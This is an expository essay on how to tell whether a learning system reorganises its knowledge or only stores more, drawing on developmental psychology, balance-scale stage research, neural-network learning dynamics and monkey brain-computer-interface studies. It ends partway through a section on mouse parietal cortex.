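# How to tell whether a learning system reorganises its knowledge or only stores more

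## What separates storing more from reorganising

A learning system is anything whose performance improves with experience, such as a child, a monkey, a neural network, or a computer program built around a language model. It can improve by adding records to those it already has or by changing how it represents what it already knew. Psychologists have argued over versions of this distinction for decades, and it now matters in practice because engineers build language-model systems that continue learning after release, some by keeping notes and some by further training. The two kinds of improvement are hard to tell apart because both can lead to exactly the same answers.

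Suppose two learners practise the hundred sums of two single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, until both get them all right. One looks each answer up in a table of a hundred entries. The other follows a rule: start at the first number and count on by the second. Their scores on those sums are the same, but a new sum such as 12 + 7 separates them. The learner with the table has no entry for it, while the learner with the rule counts on to 19. Adding the missing answer would give the table 101 entries, but that learner would still fail on 12 + 8.

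Real cases are seldom this clear-cut, because a learner may hold both a table and a rule, or have a rule that fails on some sums. Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, are about as close to the invented example as real cases get.

### The parts of a learning system

A representation is the internal state by which a system encodes an item, such as the pattern of activity in one layer of a network when it receives the number 7. The readout is the part of the system that turns a representation into an answer. If h(x) is the representation of an item x and r is the readout, the answer is r(h(x)). Answers are weak evidence about representations because they depend on both h and r. A system can improve because r changed while h stayed the same, and h can change without affecting any answer if r changes to compensate.

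Two more terms concern where a system keeps what it has learned. The weights of a network are its numerical parameters, which training changes. An external memory holds records, notes or skills outside the weights, and the system places them in the prompt (the text that a language model receives) when it needs them. *Continual Learning Exam* puts both into one equation for a single step of learning, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, writes as follows:

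(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is the external memory, e is the experience available at step n, and U is the procedure that computes the learner's next state from these. Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on new data, changes θ. In a fixed model, one whose weights do not change while it is in use, θₙ₊₁ = θₙ, so anything the system learns must go into s.

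The sums show that a change in s can be more than storage, and that a change in θ can be storage alone.

| | Storing more | Reorganising |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weights θ | Fine-tuning adds "12 + 7 = 19"; the network encodes all other sums as before | Further training leads the network to encode each number by its place in the counting order, including the numbers in the old hundred sums |
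| Change in the external memory s | The system appends the note "12 + 7 = 19" | The system replaces its hundred notes with one note on counting on, and the model now encodes the old sums as steps along a line |

In the bottom right case, rewriting the memory can change h(x) even though the weights θ stay fixed, because a language model's internal state depends on the prompt as well as on the weights. Whether it does so in a given system has to be tested, since the model might still encode every number as it did before the memory was reorganised.

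Accumulation is learning that adds or re-weights stored items without changing how the system encodes them. Reorganisation is learning that changes how the system encodes items it already knew, and affects its behaviour beyond the new data. Iteration is repeated updating by the same procedure with the same way of encoding, however many updates there are. Development is a series of reorganisations in which earlier ones change what the system can learn next.

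### Where the distinction comes from

The oldest influential version of this distinction is Jean Piaget's account of infancy. In assimilation, a baby fits a new thing into a scheme of action she already has, for instance by sucking it. In accommodation, the scheme itself changes to suit the thing. Piaget (1955), in *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, called assimilation "conservative" and accommodation "the source of changes", which sounds very like the contrast between storing and reorganising. But he thought the two were "indissociable" from the beginning, because a scheme can adjust only if the child is already applying it to something, and each adjustment becomes material for further assimilation. If he was right, pure cases of either will be rare, and it will often make more sense to ask how much of a system's encoding has changed than whether any of it has.

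Rumelhart and Norman (1976) drew a division closer to present-day usage in *Accretion, Tuning and Restructuring*, a technical report that became a book chapter in 1978. Their unit of knowledge is the schema, a general model of a kind of situation, with open slots. A schema for farming has slots for land, farmer, crops and machinery. Someone who hears that the Stewards have a carrot farm fills in the farmer and the crop and stores the result. Rumelhart and Norman called this accretion. It is how people learn dates, telephone numbers and the events of the day, and it involves "no structural changes in the information processing system itself".

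Tuning adjusts the slots of a schema but leaves its basic structure alone, as when a child who has called many kinds of animals "doggie" gradually narrows the word's meaning. In restructuring, the learner forms a new schema. They suspected that the learner usually does this by copying an old schema with changes. For example, someone who hears that a rhombus is to a square as a parallelogram is to a rectangle can form the idea of a rhombus without having seen one. The new schema also reorganises what was already in memory, and affects how easily the learner can retrieve old knowledge and how she acquires new knowledge.

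Tuning is hard to classify as either storing more or reorganising. A child who stops applying "doggie" to cats now encodes a familiar cat differently, which looks like a small reorganisation, but a typist who only gets faster may not have reorganised anything.

Rumelhart and Norman also pointed out that a beginner and an expert can both perform a task with perfect accuracy but in markedly different ways. They thought accretion was a prerequisite for restructuring, because new structures need a backlog of experience to build on. A system that has long been storing more may therefore be on its way to a reorganisation or may never reach one, and its record so far may not be enough to tell which.

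Annette Karmiloff-Smith studied what happens after a child has mastered a task, a process she called representational redescription. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) defines it as the process by which a mind gradually comes to know explicitly the information it at first only contained. She disagreed with Piaget's view that such change tends to happen in stages across all of a child's thinking.

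Karmiloff-Smith's best-known evidence comes from a task in which children tried to balance wooden blocks on a thin metal bar. Some blocks were heavier at one end, sometimes because of hidden weights. Thomas and Johnson (2025) recount in *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivism* that four- and five-year-olds eventually managed the task by feel. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse in some respects, because they had come to believe that things balance at their middle and kept starting there. Eight- and nine-year-olds paused to consider the weight first, and some could explain what they were doing. An experimenter who scored only the final balance, and only in the youngest and oldest groups, would have missed most of what had changed. The middle group's poorer performance may be a sign of reorganisation, but a learner can also get worse for other reasons, such as interference from something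 else she is learning.

Karmiloff-Smith asked eight children aged four to six to draw a person with two heads. Seven of them laboriously drew two whole bodies, each with its own arms and legs. They knew how to draw a head, but only as a step in the routine for drawing a person. She had asked children aged eight to ten to draw a person "that does not exist", and they could move parts around and add parts from other kinds of things.

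In the sequence Karmiloff-Smith proposed, a learner can end with the same behaviour it started with. *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) gives her example of French-speaking children, who at first correctly say *un mouchoir* for both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief". Later some incorrectly say *un de mouchoir* to mark the number, and later still they return to *un mouchoir*. On her account, their speech now rests on "qualitatively different representations". McClelland also stresses her view that success drives the process, whereas Piaget attributed it to conflict and contradiction. If she was right, a learner may reorganise its knowledge when it is already succeeding and its scores give no reason to expect a change.

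### Five questions to put to a case

According to all these older accounts, a score on the practised task cannot show whether a system has reorganised its knowledge or only stored more. The checklist below breaks the problem into questions that an investigator can test separately.

1. Re-encoding: does the system now encode items it already knew differently?
2. Use: does its behaviour depend on the new encoding?
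3. Reach: does the new encoding handle cases that the stored records, read in the old way, could not?
4. Persistence: does the change survive removal of the original records?
5. Effect on later learning: does the change alter what the system can learn next?

To test for re-encoding, an investigator presents the same familiar items before and after learning and compares the internal states. New items can't distinguish reorganising from storing more, because both produce new states for them. Raw differences between states can also mislead, because shuffling the units in a layer of a network and rewiring the readout to match would change every pattern without reorganising the network's knowledge. It is safer to compare relations among items, for example whether the state for 7 has come to lie between those for 6 and 8. Developmental psychologists can't read a child's representations this way,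 so they have had to infer them from errors, drawings and explanations.

Finding a new encoding does not show that the system relies on it. Investigators usually look for encodings with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal states to see what can be decoded from them. A probe might recover a number line from a network that still answers every sum from its table. The number line would then be an inert representation, meaning information that is present in the system but that its behaviour does not use. To test for use, the investigator has to intervene on the network, most simply by ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component. If the answers stay the same without the number line, they probably did not depend on it, unless some back-up took over. If they get worse, that is evidence of use, although removing a component can also cause damage unrelated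 to the encoding.

The phrase "read in the old way" matters for reach. A learner with the table of a hundred sums could answer 12 + 7 by looking up 2 + 7 and writing a 1 in front of the 9. The table already contained what she needed, but she could not have found the answer by looking up the whole sum, as she used to. Her success shows that something has changed, but she may have only added a step to the readout and left the entries as they were. Reach alone therefore does not show re-encoding.

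A system can also succeed on a new case because the case resembles one it has stored. In 1985, McClelland and Rumelhart noted a growing number of experiments in which people seemed to apply an abstract concept or rule, but their responses depended on how closely a test item matched particular training items. Success on a new case is therefore stronger evidence of reorganisation when the case is less like anything stored. If the stored sums use small numbers, 12 + 7 is a weaker test than 4,312 + 7 because it is more like them.

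To test persistence, an investigator can take the table away and ask for the old sums again, to see whether the learner can now do without the records. On Karmiloff-Smith's account, a learner can reorganise its knowledge and still keep the table. *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription* (Brook, 1998) explains that redescription adds a new format and keeps the earlier ones, so the same knowledge exists at several levels. A pianist who can start a piece from any bar, for example, may still have the fixed sequence she first learned. The test means something different for a fixed model, because everything the system has learned in use sits in the external memory. If deleting that memory removes the ability, the change may still have been a reorganisation, but one that lasted only while the text was there.

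The last question is whether earlier learning helps a system with tasks it has not yet trained on. Researchers call this benefit forward transfer. New learning can also harm earlier abilities, as in catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses them when it trains on something new. Piaget considered the forward effect more fundamental. According to *Learning Development and Education*, he held that a child can make sense of a new experience only once her general structures of thought have developed far enough.

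But plain accumulation also helps later learning. A large vocabulary makes the next book easier, and a memorised table of single-digit sums makes long addition easier. A gain on the next task is therefore not enough to show development. A better test compares the reorganised learner with one that has the same records but the old encoding. If the reorganised learner picks up something the other cannot, or picks it up much faster, the reorganisation is the likely cause. The index on Uₙ in the update equation covers the special case in which learning changes how the system learns.

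### How the questions define the terms

In the cases that follow, a change counts as reorganisation only if it meets all three criteria of re-encoding, use and reach. Without re-encoding, the gain may lie in the readout alone; without use, the new encoding may be inert; and without reach, the system may have found another way of storing the same answers. An effect on later learning that can be traced to such a change is evidence of development, though development requires a series of these changes. Testing for persistence helps locate the change and shows how long it lasts.

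This is a working definition. The field has no agreed one, and other people would draw the line elsewhere. Rumelhart and Norman said that they were not ready to propose a formal classification of learning. *Beyond representational redescription*, a commentary on Karmiloff-Smith's theory, objected that central elements of it, including behavioural success and implicit information, "elude definition". Thomas and Johnson report that Karmiloff-Smith herself eventually gave up the specific model with its phases and levels.

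Her idea was also stricter than the definition used here, because she held that redescription comes from within the learner. McClelland describes a network by Andrew Lampinen that can transform a strategy for winning a game into one for losing it, and can then do the same for games on which it never practised the transformation. He declines to call this redescription in the full sense, because Lampinen set up the process and the network did not start it itself. On the definition used here, the origin of a change does not matter. Someone who thinks it does, or that a change must persist to count, will accept fewer cases as reorganisation, especially among fixed models.

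## Children and the balance scale: are sudden stages evidence?

Besides children's errors, drawings and explanations, psychologists have used the timing of change as evidence of reorganisation. Piaget held that stable stages in a child's thinking alternate with periods of major reorganisation. If he was right, a sudden improvement may mean the child now encodes a problem differently, while slow improvement may mean she is only adding to what she knows. Much of the debate about this idea has concerned children's reasoning about a balance scale.

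### The task and its rules

The child sees a scale with pegs along both arms and weights on one peg on each side. A pin holds the arms still, and she has to predict which side would fall without it, or whether the two would balance. The correct answer depends on the torque of each side, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the centre.

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules. *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) describes these rules. They give the answers below to two sample problems, where peg 1 is nearest the centre.

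| Rule | How the child decides | Five weights on peg 1 against five on peg 3 | Five weights on peg 1 against three on peg 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Compares only the numbers of weights | Balance | The side with five falls |
| II | Compares the numbers, and considers distance only if they are equal | The peg 3 side falls | The side with five falls |
| III | Considers both, but guesses or muddles through when they conflict | The peg 3 side falls | No fixed answer |
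| IV | Compares torques | The peg 3 side falls (15 against 5) | The side with three falls (9 against 5) |

Only the first problem separates Rule I from Rule II. A child who moves from "balance" to the correct answer on it may have started to encode distance, or may have encoded it all along and only now started to use it. Her answers are the same either way, but response times can give some evidence about which is right. Van der Maas and Jansen (2003), in *What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task*, timed 191 people aged 6 to 22 and revised Rule II as a result. In their version, someone using the rule always encodes distance but does not always apply it correctly. If they are right, a child who gets the second problem wrong may already have the information she needs.

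### Criteria from catastrophe theory

Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, wanted a stricter definition of a stage transition than a burst of improvement. They took one from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in conditions can cause abrupt changes in behaviour. In the version they used, the cusp model, Z is the behaviour, and X and Y are two conditions that vary smoothly. The behaviour settles at a value that satisfies

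Z³ − YZ − X = 0

When Y is negative, each X has a single solution, so behaviour changes smoothly with X. When Y = 3, there are three solutions for any X between −2 and 2, and the middle one is unstable. Suppose X starts at −3 and slowly rises. Behaviour stays on the lowest solution until X reaches 2, where that solution disappears at Z = −1 and behaviour jumps to Z = 2. If X then falls, behaviour stays on the high solution until X reaches −2, then drops. Van der Maas and Molenaar illustrate this with a frightened dog, which attacks only after a lot of provocation but then keeps attacking even after its anger has subsided.

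This difference between the way up and the way down is hysteresis, one of eight signs, or "catastrophe flags", of such a transition. Four others accompany it: scores form two groups (bimodality), few scores fall between them (the inaccessible region), individuals jump from one group to the other, and learners who start almost alike can end up far apart (divergence). The remaining three, which can appear before a jump, are stronger reactions to a disturbance, slower recovery from it, and more variable behaviour.

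Van der Maas and Molenaar argued that researchers should look for the flags together because some of them are weak evidence alone. They replotted Bentler's 1970 results from 560 children aged four to eight on a test of conservation, the understanding that an amount stays the same when its shape or arrangement changes. The scores clearly fell into two groups, with few children in the middle. Bentler had taken this as evidence against stages because he expected a third group of children in transition, but the cusp model places such children in one of the two groups. However, the scores would look much the same if the children had improved continuously and only sped up for a while as they passed through the middle.

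They also required the conditions to change smoothly. If a child improves abruptly because something in her surroundings changed abruptly, the jump is not evidence that she reorganised her knowledge.

### What the children did

In *Evidence for the Phase Transition from Rule I to Rule II* (2001), Jansen and van der Maas looked for five of the flags. In their first experiment, 314 children aged six to ten answered 40 problems on paper. Jansen later sent the data to Schapiro and McClelland, who published a detailed breakdown.

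The children took two short tests, one early in the session and one later, each with five scored problems. A child using Rule I should get one right, and a child using Rule II should get four. On the early test, the 298 children with complete results fell mostly into two groups: 52 percent got one right and 24 percent got four, while only 13 percent got two or three.

The test for hysteresis used nine consecutive problems with equal numbers of weights on both sides. The difference in distance grew step by step and then shrank, which should make distance harder and then easier to ignore. A child with a sudden jump started answering correctly partway up and continued to the end. A child with hysteresis went back to answering "balance" on the way down, at a smaller difference than the one at which she had started answering correctly. Some children switched at the same difference in both directions.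 This Maxwell pattern does not count as a flag, because a child who simply notices large differences more easily than small ones would also produce it.

Of the 314 children, 26 showed a sudden jump, 7 showed hysteresis and 11 showed the Maxwell pattern. In a control series, where only the shade of the weights changed, 9 children showed a jump and none showed hysteresis. Perhaps a third of the jumps in the main series therefore had more to do with repetition than with distance. Few children are likely to be on the verge of a transition on any given day, so the small totals do not by themselves count against the theory. But some researchers have considered hysteresis a sufficient flag on its own, and the evidence for it in this experiment comes from seven children.

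Jansen and van der Maas gave an adapted test to another 302 children. They reported four of the five flags, all but divergence, and concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a discontinuous transition from Rule I to Rule II.

Schapiro and McClelland used the first experiment to argue for gradual change. Their percentages imply that 54 children scored one on the early test and improved on the later test. Of these, 31 moved to a score of two or three, 20 went straight to four, and 3 reached five. The jumps in the hysteresis series were often small too. Of the 26 children who jumped, 13 had missed only the first problem, where the difference in distance was smallest. A slight increase in a child's sensitivity to distance could account for a jump of that size.

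These results aren't conclusive evidence of gradual change either. Twenty of 54 is a sizeable minority, and a child who has fully adopted Rule II but makes one slip also gets a middling score of three.

### A gradual network with the same flags

In 1989 McClelland built a small neural network for this task. It has an input unit for each possible number of weights and each peg on each side, four hidden units, and one output unit for each side of the scale. Two of the hidden units receive only the numbers of weights, and the other two receive only the distances from the centre. Before training, nothing in the network represents peg 3 as farther out than peg 2. The training set contains all 625 combinations of one to five weights on one of five pegs per side, plus nine extra copies of every problem in which the distances are equal. The network therefore gets more practice at comparing weights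 than at comparing distances. Each problem changes the connections slightly, and the network contains no explicit rule.

Schapiro and McClelland tested copies of this network at many points in training. The scores fell into two groups, at one and four, as the children's had. However, the 560 test sessions produced no sudden jumps and no hysteresis, only 91 Maxwell patterns. Raijmakers, van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, had already replicated the model, tested it against criteria from catastrophe theory, and criticised it for lacking the flags seen in children. One reason is that the experimenters froze the connections during each test, so the network could not change from one problem to the next.

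Schapiro and McClelland then added random noise to the network, along with separate attention settings for weight and distance. These settings shifted a little after every answer to make the network's response more definite. The extended network showed all four flags. In 1,680 sessions there were 87 sudden jumps (5.2 percent) and 34 cases of hysteresis (2.0 percent), compared with 8.3 and 2.2 percent in the children.

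The modellers chose these mechanisms after seeing the children's data and trying several alternatives, so the close match is weak evidence that children work the same way. The network also made large leaps less often than the children did. When its score rose from one, it went straight to four about 11 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the children. But in judging what the flags can show, a good fit matters less than the fact that a system with only graded sensitivity to distance can produce them.

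A rule-based model can also produce these flags. *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas, 2003) presents a model in which, as Schapiro and McClelland describe it, the learner either retrieves distance as something worth comparing or does not. With different settings, the model produces jumps, hysteresis and Maxwell patterns. The two models represent distance in very different ways, so we cannot tell from the flags alone which kind of representation a child has.

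### Stages in a network with an exact solution

The source of the stages is hard to see in the balance scale network. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network simple enough to solve with equations. This network learns which properties belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly and an oak has bark. Activity passes from the items through one hidden layer to the properties, and each layer only multiplies and adds.

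What the network has to learn breaks down into modes, which are groups of items and properties that vary together. With a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates animals from plants and another separates the canary from the salmon. Each mode has a strength s, which is larger when the distinction explains more of the data. Let a(t) be how strongly the network's answers express a mode at time t. If the network starts with almost no knowledge, at a small value a0, then

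a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0)

where τ sets the time scale. This is the solution of τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a), which explains the shape of the curve. The rate of learning depends on what remains to be learned, s − a, but also on what the network has learned already, a. Training changes each layer in proportion to the strength of the other, and at first both are close to zero. Learning therefore begins very slowly, speeds up as the layers strengthen each other, and levels off near s.

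The network reaches half of s when t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a0 − 1). Suppose the animal–plant mode has strength 4 and the canary–salmon mode has strength 1, with a0 = 0.001 and τ = 1. The network reaches half the strength of the first mode at t = ln(3999)/8, about 1.04, and half the strength of the second at t = ln(999)/2, about 3.45.

A network without a hidden layer can learn the same answers. Its equation is b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + b0·e^(−t/τ), where b corresponds to a and b0 is its starting value. Like a, b approaches s, but this network learns fastest at the start. Both modes reach the halfway point at about 0.69τ.

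| Network and mode | 10% of s | 50% of s | 90% of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer, s = 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| Hidden layer, s = 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| No hidden layer, s = 4 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| No hidden layer, s = 1 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

At t = 2, the network with a hidden layer has almost completely learned to tell animals from plants, but is only about 5 percent of the way to telling the canary from the salmon. Because it treats the two animals nearly alike during this period, its estimate that a salmon can fly rises for a time and later falls. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. They proved that the network without a hidden layer never makes such an error, because its estimate of each property moves steadily towards the correct value. A temporary decline in performance on particular items, like the one in Karmiloff-Smith's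 block-balancing children, can therefore come from gradual training on unchanging data.

The network with a hidden layer also reorganises its knowledge in the sense used here. Its representation of an item along a given mode is √a(t) times the item's position on that mode, so its representations of the canary and the salmon start close together and later move apart. Its answers depend on these representations because everything passes through the hidden layer.

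The new encoding also changes how the network generalises beyond its training data. If the network learns that the canary has a new property by changing only the connections from the hidden layer to that property, how strongly it extends the property to the salmon depends on how similar the two representations are. In the worked example, leaving aside the mode that all four items share, the salmon receives the property at 0.95 of its full strength at t = 2 but at only 0.33 when training is complete. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this decline may be why older children extend a new fact to fewer things. If the network had no hidden layer and the items' inputs had nothing in common, learning the property for the canary would not affect the salmon at all.

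The same equation gives equally steep curves for plain storage, so a steep curve does not by itself show reorganisation. If two items share no properties, and one has sixteen properties while the other has one, each item forms its own mode. The strengths of the two modes are in the ratio 4 to 1, because strength grows with the square root of the number of properties. The network stores the items as two unrelated lists, learning the sixteen properties in one step and the single property in a later one, on the same two curves as before.

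The apparent suddenness also depends on where the network starts. If a0 is a millionth instead of a thousandth, the stronger mode reaches 10 percent at t = 1.63 instead of 0.76, but the rise from 10 to 90 percent still takes 0.55. The longer wait makes the step look sharper, although the network learns the same thing.

A fixed order of stages is not evidence of development either. The network always learns the animal–plant distinction before the canary–salmon one, but in the exact solution each mode follows its own curve, so the first does not prepare the way for the second. If the animal–plant distinction were missing from the data and the canary–salmon mode were unchanged, the network would still be halfway through learning the canary–salmon distinction at 3.45.

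### When the score makes the jump

The choice of measurement can also make a change look sudden. In the first part of each curve, a(t) is very close to a0·e^(2st/τ), so its logarithm rises in a straight line from the beginning. A plot of a shows a long wait and then a jump, while a plot of log a for the same network shows steady progress before levelling off.

Language model researchers have had a similar dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and noted that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports their argument that jumps in all-or-nothing scores become smooth curves when researchers instead use the probability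 the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). It still treats the question as contested.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with probability p, and errors are independent. An exact-match score counts the answer only if all ten tokens are correct, which has probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score rises from 0.1 percent to 3 percent, which could easily look like no progress. It then reaches 35 percent at p = 0.9 and 90 percent at p = 0.99. These comparisons are between models of different sizes, and a child's stages are changes in one learner, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

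This problem applies particularly to the balance scale because a child can give only three answers. In McClelland's network, the experimenters count the answer as "left side falls" once the left output unit passes two thirds, so a small rise from 0.65 to 0.68 changes the recorded answer from "balance" to "left side falls". Schapiro and McClelland report that when Wilkening and Anderson used versions of the task that allowed graded answers, a weighted combination of weight and distance described the children's answers better than rules like Siegler's did.

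The choice of statistical method can also affect the result. Jansen and van der Maas sorted the children into groups estimated from the data, separately for the early and later tests. In that analysis, the share of children using Rule II fell from 39 to 32 percent, although scores had improved. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the early test's groups to both tests, the share rose from 39 to 50 percent.

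The objection about scoring has limits. A smooth measure does not rule out reorganisation, since Saxe and colleagues' network re-encodes its items along smooth curves. Averaging can also hide real jumps, because if a thousand children each jump on a different day, their mean score rises smoothly. A harsh score does not easily explain hysteresis either. If a child's sensitivity to distance stays the same throughout the series, a cut-off will make her switch at the same difference whether the difference is growing or shrinking, apart from noise. Real hysteresis requires something to carry over from earlier problems. In the extended balance scale network, that was a shift of attention lasting one test session, a much smaller change than a new way of encoding the problem.

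A jump is therefore good evidence that something changed quickly on the scale the investigator chose, and hysteresis is evidence that the learner's recent history also matters. Neither distinguishes reorganisation from the storage of a new item or a change in attention. But a jump can help the investigator decide when to compare the learner's encodings. In an artificial network, the investigator can compare them directly, both when a network suddenly generalises long after fitting its training problems and when a language model changes abruptly as its prompt grows longer.

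The comparison has to be indirect in children, and how long a change lasts may be more informative than how fast it happened. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, found that feedback changed the performance of children who used either Rule I or Rule II. Two weeks later, the change had lasted only in those who had started with Rule I.

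## Monkeys moving a cursor: old activity patterns reused or new ones formed

With electrodes in an animal's brain, an investigator can record neural activity before and after learning instead of inferring what changed from the animal's answers. But usually nobody knows exactly how that activity produces behaviour, so it is hard to tell which changes matter. With a brain-computer interface, the animal moves a cursor on a screen by its neural activity alone, and the experimenter knows how the activity produces movement because she sets the rule, or mapping, that converts one into the other. She can change the mapping, work out which activity would solve the new task, and see whether the animal produces it.

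### The patterns a monkey normally produces

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, trained two rhesus macaques, J and L, on such a task. Electrodes in each monkey's primary motor cortex, a region that controls movement, provided 85 to 91 usable signals a day. Each signal, which they called a neural unit, was a count of the electrical spikes near one electrode. The monkey had 7.5 seconds to steer the cursor from the centre of the screen to one of eight surrounding targets, and got juice if he succeeded. With a familiar mapping he needed about one second, and his arm barely moved.

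The activity of 90 units at one moment is a list of 90 numbers, or a point in a space with 90 dimensions. These points occupy only a small part of the space because the units tend to rise and fall together. The intrinsic manifold is the part that contains the population's natural patterns. Sadtler and colleagues estimated it every day from about 80 trials, using factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many correlated signals by a few underlying factors:

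u ≈ Λz

Here u is the activity of the units, z is a list of ten factors, and Λ gives how strongly each factor drives each unit. Whatever values the factors take, Λz stays within a flat ten-dimensional slice of the larger space. The choice of ten was partly for convenience. The best-fitting number varied from 4 to 16 between days and averaged 9.8.

Suppose there are only three units, and units 1 and 3 always have the same activity. Every natural pattern has the form (a, b, a), and these patterns make up a plane. At first the cursor's speed is a. If the experimenter makes the speed equal to b instead, the monkey can regain control with patterns he already has, by varying unit 2 as he used to vary the other two. But if the experimenter makes the speed equal to the difference between units 1 and 3, no natural pattern moves the cursor, so the monkey has to learn new patterns in which those two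 units have different activity.

### Two ways to change the mapping

Sadtler and colleagues could make either kind of change because their mapping had two steps. One step, L, estimates the ten factors from the units, and the next, K, turns the factors into a cursor velocity v. Leaving out a term that smooths the movement, the three mappings were:

- Familiar: v = K·L·u
- Changed within the manifold: v = K·P·L·u, where P shuffles the factors
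- Changed to lie outside the manifold: v = K·L·Q·u, where Q shuffles the units

Under a within-manifold mapping, the monkey has to learn which way each of his natural patterns now moves the cursor. To regain full control under an outside-manifold mapping, he has to make the units rise and fall together in new combinations. The real outside-manifold mappings were less extreme than the one in the three-unit example, because the old patterns still moved the cursor, though wrongly. A monkey could perhaps have recovered part of his performance by reusing them.

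Monkey J had 600 trials with each changed mapping, and monkey L had 400. Performance dropped at first with both kinds of mapping. Sadtler and colleagues scored how much of this loss the monkey recovered in his best 50 trials, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The monkeys generally regained good control in 42 sessions with within-manifold mappings, but their performance remained poor in 54 sessions with outside-manifold mappings. The difference was statistically significant in both animals (P < 10⁻⁶ for J and P < 10⁻³ for L).

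When the familiar mapping returned after a within-manifold session, the monkeys briefly did worse than before, a common sign of learning. They showed no such after-effect following outside-manifold sessions, although the difference was statistically significant only in monkey J.

In case the outside-manifold mappings were harder in some other way, Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of mapping for the initial drop in performance, the angle between the old and new mappings, and how much individual units would have to change. For monkey L, they also equalised the number of possible shuffles. None of these factors explained the difference.

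The monkeys' existing activity patterns therefore predicted what they could learn in the next few hours. This is relevant to the checklist's question about later learning, but it is not evidence of development. Over weeks and months of sessions, neither monkey got better at learning changed mappings.

### How the monkeys reused old patterns

The group, based at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, next investigated how the monkeys had learned the within-manifold mappings. In 2018 they published an analysis of 48 sessions from J, L and a third monkey, N. For each of three possible strategies, they worked out what the activity would look like after learning.

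| Strategy | What the monkey does | Predicted set of patterns | Predicted performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realignment | Produces whichever patterns within the manifold work best with the new mapping | Expands to include new patterns | Much better than the monkeys achieved |
| Rescaling | Varies a factor more if the new mapping has weakened its effect, and less if it has strengthened it | Changes shape | Slightly better than the monkeys achieved |
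| Reassociation | Uses existing patterns for different movements | Stays the same | Close to what the monkeys achieved |

The group compared the last 50 trials with the familiar mapping to the best 50 with the changed one. They measured how far each pattern after learning was from the most similar patterns before learning, on a scale where zero meant the overall set had not changed. The distances were near zero, which is consistent with reassociation. But the patterns used for individual movements had changed. To move the cursor to the lower left, for example, a monkey might now use patterns that had previously gone with other directions.

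A small amount of realignment could have been hard to detect in the overall set of patterns. If the patterns for each movement had shifted only 15 percent of the way towards the ideal ones, that would have been enough to explain the monkeys' performance. But the patterns for individual movements had changed much more than this explanation predicted, so the group rejected it. They did find slight signs of realignment alongside reassociation.

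The monkeys remained slower than they had been with the familiar mapping. They could have improved further by producing new patterns within the manifold, but their set of patterns did not change more in sessions where new ones would have helped more.

Whether reassociation counts as re-encoding depends on what the investigator compares. The monkey encodes a given intended movement, such as "up and to the right", differently after learning, and the mapping guarantees that his behaviour depends on the new pattern. But the whole set of patterns stays almost the same. The group thought that motor cortex was more likely to be receiving different inputs than to have changed its own connections. The monkeys practised and performed with the same eight targets, so the experiment did not test reach. Reassociation is more than adding a record, but on this evidence it does not meet all three criteria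 for reorganisation.

### New patterns after days of practice

Sadtler and colleagues had suggested that monkeys might need several days to learn an outside-manifold mapping. In 2019 the group reported that monkeys could learn one with several days of practice. The monkeys began to produce patterns absent from the earlier recordings, and some of these improved their control of the cursor. Because the experimenters had set the mapping themselves, they could work out how the new patterns affected the cursor and argue that these patterns caused the improvement.

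This design is strong because it defines in advance what would count as a new structure, namely activity patterns outside a measured manifold that move the cursor correctly under a given mapping. An investigator who only looked for differences afterwards would almost certainly find some among 90 noisy signals. The within-manifold sessions also serve as a comparison, since performance improves in them without a new structure.

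"New" still only means that the pattern was not seen in the earlier recordings. The manifold is estimated from a short session of one simple task, and *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes that simple tasks may be one reason neural activity appears to have so few dimensions. A monkey might have produced the same pattern years earlier while climbing or picking fruit. *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation* points out that it is hard to characterise everything an animal has learned to do in its life, which makes this possibility difficult to rule out. If so, days of practice may have helped the monkey to find an old pattern again.

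In a 2025 follow-up, the group studied the order of activity patterns as well as the patterns themselves by challenging animals to produce a natural sequence in reverse. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the animals could not, even with visual feedback and a reward. In the commentary *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) describes the result as evidence that these sequences cannot change rapidly. Whether longer practice could change them is a separate question, as it was for the outside-manifold mappings.

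### Patterns that change while behaviour stays the same

In mice, neural activity can change a great deal without any obvious change in performance. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (*Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, 2017) tracked neurons for a month while mice ran through a virtual maze they had already mastered. The neurons were in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links what an animal senses to what it does. The study's data cover five mice and 182 recording sessions.

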